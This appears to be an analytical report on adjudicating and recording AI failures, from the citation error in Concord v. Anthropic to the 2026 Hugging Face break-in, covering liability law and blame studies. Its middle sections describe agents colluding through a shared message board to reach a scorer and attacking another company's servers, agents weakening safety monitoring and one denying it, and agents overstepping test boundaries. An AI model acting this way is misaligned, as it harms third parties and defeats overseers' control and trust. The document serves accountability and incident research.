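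The evidence for structured items is weaker, since none of these studies compared reviews of the same records with and without them. Their main advantage is showing where two coders disagree. For the bridge, the items could cover whether the leaflet gave the year, whether the assistant opened it, whether another source gave 1973, and whether the instructions allowed the assistant to abstain. Doctors already use the revised Safer Dx where software is part of the process. In *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, a program asked patients about 20 questions and gave the doctor a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses. An extra item on whether the list included the correct diagnosis would help reviewers tell whether the list was poor or the doctor ignored a good one.

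Investigators can test explanations of a model's failure more directly than explanations of a diagnostic error, because a coder can restore exactly the information the model had and run it again to see whether it could have got the answer right. They can't repeat a patient's first appointment to see what the same doctor would do in twenty more attempts. The nearest substitute is to give the case to other doctors. In one of the schizophrenia cases that Boberg and colleagues used, only 37% chose the reference diagnosis, so it would be unfair to treat a doctor who missed it as unusually careless.

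A doctor can describe a decision from memory. Ey and colleagues warn that such memories are prone to bias and give only one person's view, but the doctor was there and may recall things missing from the notes, such as a crowded ward or a phone call. A model questioned afterwards usually has only the transcript, and its account may change with the wording of the question, as Mythos 5's did. Investigators should therefore rely more on reruns for a model than for a doctor, and interview the people involved, who may remember details missing from the log.

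## Deciding a case when the parties still disagree

A developer and a user can see the same log and test results and still choose different labels. Adjudication decides such cases. A workable procedure has six steps: agreeing on the facts, letting each party submit its classification with evidence, appointing a decider with no stake in the outcome, stating the standard of proof, publishing any dissent, and reopening the case if new evidence appears. Each step involves a choice, and the dispute over the bridge date, which the developer calls a "slip" and the user calls a "fabrication", illustrates most of these choices.

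### The six steps

The parties can write the statement of facts together, or the decider can write it after hearing both. A joint statement is quicker, and neither side can easily go back on it. It also tends to narrow the dispute, as it could have done for the citation in *Concord v. Anthropic*. But a user who has never seen the log can't negotiate over what it contains. The developer should hand over the log first. If the developer won't, the decider should write the statement and list what is missing.

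If both parties submit their classifications at the same time, neither can tailor its label to the other's evidence. If they take turns, the second can respond to the first, which matters when only the developer could run the tests. Simultaneous submissions followed by one round of replies give most of both benefits. The decider should be free to choose a label that neither party proposed. Arbitrators in some pay disputes must pick one side's offer, which discourages extreme demands, but that rule could force the wrong label on the bridge answer, which might be both a slip and a fabrication, or neither.

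The developer's own staff know the system best and could decide the case right away, but their employer has a stake in the result. An outside expert would take longer and need access to the system. A panel of three costs more than a single expert, but if each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. That gain disappears if each party appoints one member who always votes for it, because the chair then decides every case alone, so it is better for all three members to be neutral. An investigator who will need the developer's permission to examine the next case also has a stake in this one.

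How sure the decider must be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If wrongly applying a label does harm *a*, and wrongly withholding it does harm *b*, the decider should apply the label when the probability that it is correct exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the harms are equal, the label only has to be more likely correct than not, which seems right for a small refund. If a false public finding of a knowing violation is three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 75%. A 60% probability would then justify the refund but not the public finding. The decider should set the threshold before seeing the evidence, and should also say who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the case. A user shouldn't lose because the developer deleted the log after receiving the complaint. If the log expired on schedule before anyone complained, there is much less reason to hold its absence against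 the developer.

Any dissent should be published with the decision and stay on the record, as coders' original labels do, so that later readers can see whether the parties disagreed about a fact, a standard or the meaning of a word. The drawback is that a decision with a published dissent is harder to count and to act on.

A final decision also lets the user spend the refund and the developer plan the repair. But Anthropic changed its own label within six weeks, after reruns, so a rule against reopening cases would make some errors permanent. A reasonable compromise is to reopen a case only for evidence that could change the label and that the parties could not have produced earlier, and to let any refund stand even if the label changes.

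### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Air accident investigators have long had rules for recording disagreement. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. One of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS, a flight-control system that relied on that one sensor, responded as if the aircraft might stall and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

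Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report in December 2022. It named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause and focused mostly on the aircraft's design and what Boeing had told airlines and pilots.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but thought the finding was incomplete. In its view, a crew that managed the emergency using the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft, and the airline had not prepared its pilots well enough. The French bureau, the BEA, which had read out the flight recorders at Ethiopia's request, also wanted more about the crew. It noted that before MCAS first acted, the crew had not carried out the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed, and the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot. It also noted that the crew later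 left the thrust high, and the growing speed made the controls too heavy to move.

It can be true both that the aircraft would not have dived without the MCAS commands and that different actions by the crew could have saved it. Much of the dispute is about whether a "probable cause" should include the second claim as well as the first. The second claim is also harder to establish, because it depends on what two pilots could have managed in a few minutes of alarms, and such judgements are prone to hindsight bias. The investigators also disagreed on a simpler question, why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians attributed the failure to an electrical fault, and the NTSB to an impact, most likely with a bird. More physical evidence could in principle settle that question.

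Every party to the dispute could be suspected of bias. The Ethiopian government owned the airline and ran the bureau, while the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. The BEA had a less obvious stake, so its agreement with the NTSB about the crew is some evidence for that view, though both agencies worked from the same recordings.

International rules require the investigating state to send its draft report to the other states involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. The investigating state must then either change the report to reflect their comments or, if they wish, attach the comments. The NTSB complained that the final report only linked to an outdated version of its comments. The BEA found that Ethiopia had not attached the BEA's comments either. Both agencies published their comments themselves. In January 2023 the NTSB added more because the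 final text differed from the last draft it had seen.

Those comments let a reader see that all three agencies accepted the role of MCAS, and find exactly where they disagreed. A negotiated sentence about "design and crew factors" would have hidden both. But the comments survived intact because two government agencies had websites and a reason to publish them there, and an individual user may have neither. An adjudicator of AI failures should therefore put each dissent in the same file as the decision, and let the dissenter check the final text before publication.

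### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software vulnerability to break into a target program. The agent must then retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

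OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. But agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They began with login credentials that one agent had found exposed on the internet, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server return unrelated files.

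OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue but later concluded that the models had been "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

To examine the motives more closely, Wijk and colleagues had a model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, the program that would grade them, and 89 in task solutions or the records of other attempts, so at least 86 had both motives. The analysis classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions as the main motive for about 30, though the investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

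Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They were interested in the scorer because they believed it would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not installed that check, so they could have just submitted the flag. Their attack on Hugging Face resulted partly from this mistaken belief.

That mistake doesn't make the break-in a mistake. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the break-in was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the activity as malicious and declined to join. The investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. "Knowing violation" fits well for the agents that acknowledged the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

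The label is less certain for all 700 agents. Wijk and colleagues checked the agents' awareness by running a classifier on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. Even if a random sample of 30 contained no exceptions, up to about 10% of all transcripts could still be exceptions. Agents on the board also received requests from other agents and may have taken them for instructions. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover whether this explained their behaviour. The record should therefore give the number of agents whose reasoning supports the label and leave the others undetermined.

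### The argument that humans failed

On 11 September the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an analysis whose title blamed the breach on human decisions instead of rogue AI. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) cites it to support his view that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly. A week after the analysis appeared, *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) presented the incident to a wider audience as human error.

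There is good evidence for human failure. Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI separated the agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. A security engineer would call that a familiar design fault. OpenAI also had warnings. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, wiped the message store on 6 July and approved new experiments the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents were writing to one another again.

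In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that an investigation focused on the models' behaviour may build the company's defence for it. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and object that much of the public language about these inquiries adopts the "rogue agent" description.

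These accounts mostly answer different questions:

| Account | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What kind of problem was it? | At first a security issue, later misaligned strategies on hard tasks |
| Wijk and colleagues | Why did the agents attack, and did they recognise that it was out of scope? | Mainly to learn about the scorer; many did recognise it |
| Horatau | Why could they get out? | Poor isolation |
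| Nguyen and colleagues | Whose decisions should investigators examine? | Management's, and those about the test environment |

All four answers can be true, because, as with flight 302, one failure started the dangerous sequence and another let it continue.

The accounts do conflict on two points, though, the first of which is the motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written in July, describes the goal as stealing test solutions. In the August findings, the main goal was learning about the scorer. The August findings are better evidence because they rest on the agents' reasoning, but the two motives overlap, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

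The second conflict is about whether the agents did as they were told. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward as saying that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", though he adds that it cheated. Higgins goes further and says the agents coordinated because they were instructed to. Wijk and colleagues found that the task instructions limited each agent to one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail, so the claim that the agents merely followed instructions is wrong on this point. Higgins also argues that either OpenAI permitted the access or its restrictions were inadequate. The restrictions very likely were inadequate, but that does not mean OpenAI permitted the access.

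### Two test incidents and two cases of disabled monitoring

OpenAI has labeled other incidents differently. In August, OpenAI (2026) described two tests run by outside partners in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries. It attributed both incidents to test configurations and controls combined with the models' growing abilities.

In the first case, at the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of 19 such events. It registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The prompt named the networks the model could attack but did not explain how it could use the open internet. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause. In the second case, the testing company Irregular told the models that they had no internet access when they did, and a model attacked a real website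 with the same name as its fictional target.

OpenAI writes that the model in the second test mistook the site for part of the simulation. That may be right, in which case the failure would count as a mistake. But reruns led Anthropic to withdraw a similar account of its own models, so the label should be provisional until somebody reruns this test.

In October, ABC News reported on two further cases, in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent could be over-persistent, meaning that it tends to keep going, whether or not it recognised that OpenAI would object. "Benign" implies that it didn't recognise this. One of the agents also falsely denied what it had done, and persistence alone doesn't explain a denial, so the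 denial needs its own entry. An adjudicator should record the cause as undetermined, with over-persistence as a hypothesis to test. OpenAI could start by rerunning the sessions with an explicit instruction to leave the monitoring on.

### METR's proposal for outside investigations

METR argued in July 2026 that developers should not run such tests alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

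The proposed questions cover the behaviour and its root cause. On the behaviour, investigators would ask which models were involved, under what conditions and safeguards, how the models' reasoning developed, whether the models deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. On the root cause, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

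METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first to establish basic facts. The August investigation was narrow by this standard:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, after an initial plan for two |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
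| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The missing model matters most for classification because, without it, the investigators could read what the agents had written but could not rerun the agents to test their motives. OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. If the company keeps the encrypted copy, a later investigator might still be able to run those tests, so keeping the case open includes preserving that copy.

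Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. A decider should have no stake in the case, so another company's model would have been a better choice for at least a sample of the transcripts.

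METR does not appear to have published a comparable investigation of Anthropic's incidents. The posts listed on its site on 23 November 2026 include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but no such investigation. But the list is incomplete, since it omits the August report on Hugging Face.

### Whether an invited investigator is independent

OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions in advance, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases many others. In a letter of 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company whether it had denied the investigators any information and why they had received data for such a limited period.

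Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the think tank LawAI, make the objection more generally. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that, as far as they know, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They compare the situation to a plane crash and call for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony and the expertise to examine the systems involved. They argue that no US agency currently has both the mandate and the expertise.

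Wijk and colleagues reply to some of this in their report. They took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also invited them back twice and supplied broader data after they pointed out gaps. The researchers acknowledge that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

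This is a fairly good defence of their answers, since the findings were embarrassing for OpenAI and an investigator under its influence would hardly have published them. It is a weaker defence of the questions they were asked to answer. The agreed list covered the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. It left out how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, the topics on which someone arguing for human failure would most need evidence. Someone who reads only the August report will therefore find far more support for "misalignment" than for "management failure", even if every sentence in it is correct.

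A public investigator with legal powers could choose its own questions, but it would take time to set up, and developers might volunteer less information to it. Until one exists, an invited investigation is much better than none. An invited investigation would be more independent if the developer had no say over the questions and someone outside the company reviewed each proposed redaction.

### When the label decides who hears about a case

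Outsiders cannot judge an incident that the developer keeps to itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had also communicated through roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks and kept it quiet.

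OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident and the wiki case as misalignment similar to examples it had already shared. The distinction is reasonable, since the first involved a break-in at another company and the second looked more like a research finding. But OpenAI classified the cases privately, and its classification determined how soon anyone else could question it.

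OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment and that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies. It promised a framework within weeks. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which it already had some obligations. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that a disused wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly. Reports under the code go to the authorities, not the public.

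A reporting rule would close that gap if it were triggered by something visible from outside, such as an agent writing to a system beyond its test environment. The developer would report the event within a fixed number of days and could leave the cause undetermined. The wiki posts would have qualified on the first day, whether OpenAI considered them a security matter, misalignment or neither.

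## Recording failures so that someone can be held to account

Even when a developer reports a failure promptly, outsiders have to work out who owed what to whom, who could have prevented the harm and who must repair it. They can't tell this from the labels "slip", "knowledge gap" and "fabrication". Even if the wrong bridge date was a slip, the deployer may have promised to check it, and the engineer who relied on it may have had a drawing on the desk that showed the right year.

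The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). So many people help to build a computer system that none of them seems responsible when it fails. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody answers for a particular one. People blame the computer itself. And companies claim ownership of their software while refusing liability for what it does. All four barriers also arise in disputes about AI. Calling an error a "slip" can work like calling it a "bug" if it suggests that the error was bound to happen now and then, and calling a system a "rogue agent" can be a way of blaming the computer.

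Nissenbaum also separated accountability from the duty to compensate. An insurer can pay for a user's loss without anyone finding out who should have acted differently, so a failure record needs one entry for the remedy and another for who could have prevented the harm.

Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In the citation dispute in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the closest person was whoever checked the footnotes at Latham & Watkins. The term doesn't fit that person well, because opening the link and comparing the title would have taken a minute. It would fit better if the firm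 had given one employee 400 citations to check in an afternoon.

### Liability for a defective product

Someone harmed by a product can sometimes win compensation without showing why it failed. The European Union's new product liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (Some guides say after 9 December, a date the EU corrected in May.) A manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault, and software counts as a product. The recitals, explanatory notes at the start of the law, confirm that this includes AI systems (European Parliament and Council, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024).

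A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If an agent sold in 2027 deletes somebody's family photographs, their owner could argue that the agent was defective, whether it misdirected a variable or went too far in tidying up.

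The owner would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, with help from several rules:

- Once the owner has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. This can include new documents that the developer has to create by compiling or classifying what it holds.
- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. A product that lacks legally required logging breaks such a rule.
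- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The owner doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The developer can rebut each presumption. It is also unclear when the presumptions apply, because the law doesn't define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulties". Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey of national drafts, notes that Sweden's bill seems to allow the first presumption even when the developer disputes the malfunction. An agent wiping a home folder would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but a wrong answer that looks plausible might not.

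The mechanism matters more for the defences. A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and whether it can prove this depends on what the defect was. Jones Day reports that Germany and Sweden plan to keep this defence and that Finland's draft omits it. A company that supplies a model as a component can avoid liability by proving that the fault came from the design of the deployer's product or from the deployer's instructions. If both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then argue over their shares. The mechanism may therefore determine how the companies split the compensation, even if it made no difference to the injured person.

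The Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial losses and data that the owner used for work, even partly. An engineer who lost a contract over the wrong bridge date couldn't claim under it, and neither could the owner of a production database like the one Bruno Lemos lost. Information is not a product under the Directive, and the recitals give media files and e-books as examples. They don't make clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as information or as the effect of running software.

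People with other losses must rely on contracts or national law, and contracts may not help them. JPMorgan, for example, leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. A member of the European Parliament interviewed in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) wants new rules, but lawmakers are split over bringing AI liability rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

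Even the rules that exist may take effect late, because each country has to write the Directive into its own law. Only Hungary had done so in June 2026, according to Jones Day. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A person harmed by an AI output may be neither its developer nor its user. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a German publisher together with the word for "scam". The AI Overview, a summary that Google's model writes for some searches, began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine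 of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. The overview's answer was newly worded and, more importantly, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the text with those pages, and only Google could influence the algorithms. The court also noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue over such claims, because the owners of the linked sites had never made them.

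Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that people remain liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's explanation that overviews can occasionally miss context or misinterpret web content. This may be how the error happened, since the model seems to have confused the publisher with other companies. But the injunction didn't depend on that explanation, because under German law a court can order someone to stop such an interference without finding fault, although damages usually require fault.

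The publishers' evidence consisted of the overviews, the linked pages and an affidavit that the alleged connections did not exist. They could collect all of it without seeing Google's logs. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds a timeline that is also relevant to prevention. The publishers complained on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the publishers to an online form. A search on 10 February produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

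The court rejected one of the publishers' requests because the sentence they wanted to ban appeared in neither overview. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would not prohibit an inference. A record should therefore quote the output exactly, since someone relying on a paraphrase can lose a valid claim or bring one that the output doesn't support.

Courts disagree about whose statement an overview is. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to attribute AI search summaries to the operator, because it thought users understood them as summaries of other people's websites. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the two decisions. The Berlin case involved trademarks and unfair competition, so the rulings don't contradict each other directly. In June, Google was preparing to appeal the Munich decision, according to So's *Google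 pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

### When foreseeability matters

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show fault. In American law, the defendant must have owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused the injury. The injury must also be closely enough connected to the breach, which courts commonly test by asking whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The mechanism of the failure can matter because it affects what the developer should have expected.

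OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol had warned that the model could be overeager. If overeagerness caused a deletion, the user can argue that OpenAI foresaw the danger, but the warning is weaker evidence of this if the cause was a misdirected variable. The user could still argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the general risk of an agent deleting the wrong files. Courts often ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not every detail of how it happened, so the exact cause may not decide the case.

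A knowledge gap raises a similar question. A developer can't list every bridge whose opening date its model doesn't know, but it can test whether the model makes up dates by asking about invented bridges. If the model does, a wrong date for some real bridge is foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which bridge.

Foreseeability applies to users too, so someone who gave an agent full access to a computer and ignored advice to keep backups may bear part of the fault. Under the EU Directive, a court can reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage.

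### Whom people blame

The way a record describes a case also affects blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

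Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault at least once. They did so most often for the manuscript and the data loss, which the researchers had written so that the deployer helped cause the harm. The table shows how three participants reassigned the AI's share after giving identical answers about the manuscript.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
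|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third raised the victim's and the user's shares and lowered the deployer's.

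In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Counting any such movement as a loss from the deployer's proper share assumes that the deployer should answer for everything the AI does. In 26 of 95 judgments, the victim or user received more blame than proportional scaling would explain, which is better evidence that blame shifts towards people who didn't supply the system. But nobody divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

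The participants also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it was able to do so. These answers predicted which party would get more fault. When two parties differed in duty and ability, the one with more received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. The answers were much worse at predicting how much fault each party would get. When two parties had the same duty and ability, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. A record can therefore usefully state each party's duty and ability, but percentages of fault would look more precise than they are.

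In the last stage, the researchers explained rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change who pays. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who did not learn about it. But those who crossed it often gave a new factual reason. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it could owe the whole compensation. The participant explained this by assuming that the deployer had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, which the case description didn't mention. Parties should therefore settle the facts before anyone calculates how those facts affect compensation.

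Leaving a party out also changes the result. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. The first 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, when the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62.

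When the researchers added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Dividing the AI into parts also lowered the user's rating. The user's average causal rating was 51 when the story had one AI system, but 25 when a different group read that a language model planned the theft and a separate tool carried it out, although the user had done the same thing. Ratings do vary between groups, and the same one-system story produced an average of 42 in the first experiment, but that 9-point difference is much smaller than the 26-point drop.

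These were short stories about a crime, and people might judge a wrong date or a deleted file differently. The results still suggest some rules for writing records. Every record should name the developer and the deployer, even if nobody yet suspects them. It should describe the system in the same detail whoever fills in the form. The entry for prevention should list only people and organisations, because an AI system can't pay, and any fault assigned to it may later shift to the victim.

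### A record with eight fields

The table below shows a record that separates the main questions. Some entries can be left blank until somebody has tested the mechanism, but most need to be filled in before then.

| Field | Who fills it in | Can it wait for the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure | User drafts; developer or deployer adds the log | No |
| Standard breached | User states one; others may add theirs | No |
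| Mechanism, with strength of evidence | Whoever ran the tests; someone outside that team reviews it | Yes, marked "not established" |
| Contributing conditions | Each party lists what it controlled | Known conditions can't; others can follow |
| Who could have prevented it | Each party proposes names; a neutral reviewer decides | A first version can't |
| Remedy | Deployer for the user's loss; developer for changes to the model | Containment and compensation can't; lasting repairs often can |
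| Dissent | The party that disagrees, in its own words | No |
| Revisions | Whoever keeps the record, with dates and reasons | No |

The strength of the evidence needs a scale that two people could apply in the same way. One possibility has four levels:

1. Somebody has suggested the mechanism.
2. The log is consistent with it.
3. Reruns reproduce the failure under the same conditions.
4. Changing the suspected cause, and nothing else, makes the failure stop or become much rarer.

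On the public evidence, OpenAI's explanation of the deleted home folders would be at the second level. Evidence at the third level shows that the failure is repeatable but does little to separate competing explanations, which is why the fourth level is important. The entry should also include test results that count against a mechanism.

For "who could have prevented it", the reviewer should record what each person or organisation had a duty to do, and whether they had the time, information and means to do it. An employee who had to check 400 citations in one afternoon had the duty but not the time. The employer, who set the deadline, had both the duty and the means to prevent the failure. Writing this down makes it harder to turn the employee into a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

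Within the developer's company, the people who manage a risk shouldn't be the only ones who assess related failures. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to assign them. Someone responsible for assurance, rather than the risk's owner, could review the mechanism field. For a serious dispute, the reviewer should come from outside the company.

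Article 73 of the EU AI Act already lets the provider of a high-risk AI system send an incomplete report of a serious incident and finish it later. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some other cases. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain kinds of harm, so a provider would struggle to avoid reporting by arguing that nothing had malfunctioned.

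Under Article 73, the provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This protects the reruns that the mechanism field depends on. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems from August 2026 until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Companies can start keeping such records before the law requires it.

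### The citation case as a completed record

The citation in *Concord v. Anthropic* would produce the following record, based on what the parties and the judge said in public.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed failure | A lawyer gave Claude a link to a real article and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link with the wrong title and authors. The citation went into a court filing. |
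| Standard breached | A reader should be able to find a cited article by its title and authors. The filing met a second standard, that a real source should support the claim. |
| Mechanism, with strength of evidence | Not established. Claude may have invented the names without opening the link, or opened the page and failed to copy them. Both are only suggestions (level 1). |
| Contributing conditions | The firm used Claude for formatting. Its manual check missed this error and wording errors in other citations. Whether Claude could open web pages in that session is not public. |
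| Who could have prevented it | Latham & Watkins had the duty and the means to compare the citation with the article. Olivia Chen, who signed the declaration, could have noticed an unfamiliar title. Anthropic, as developer, could have trained Claude to say when it had not read a page. |
| Remedy | The judge struck the part of the declaration that relied on the citation. The firm should compare titles and authors with the linked page. The change to Claude depends on the mechanism. |
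| Dissent | The publishers' lawyer called the citation a complete fabrication. Anthropic's lawyers called it an honest citation mistake. |
| Revisions | May 2025: the publishers report that no such article exists. 15 May: the firm identifies the real article and Claude's part in the error. Later in May: the judge treats the error as an AI hallucination. |

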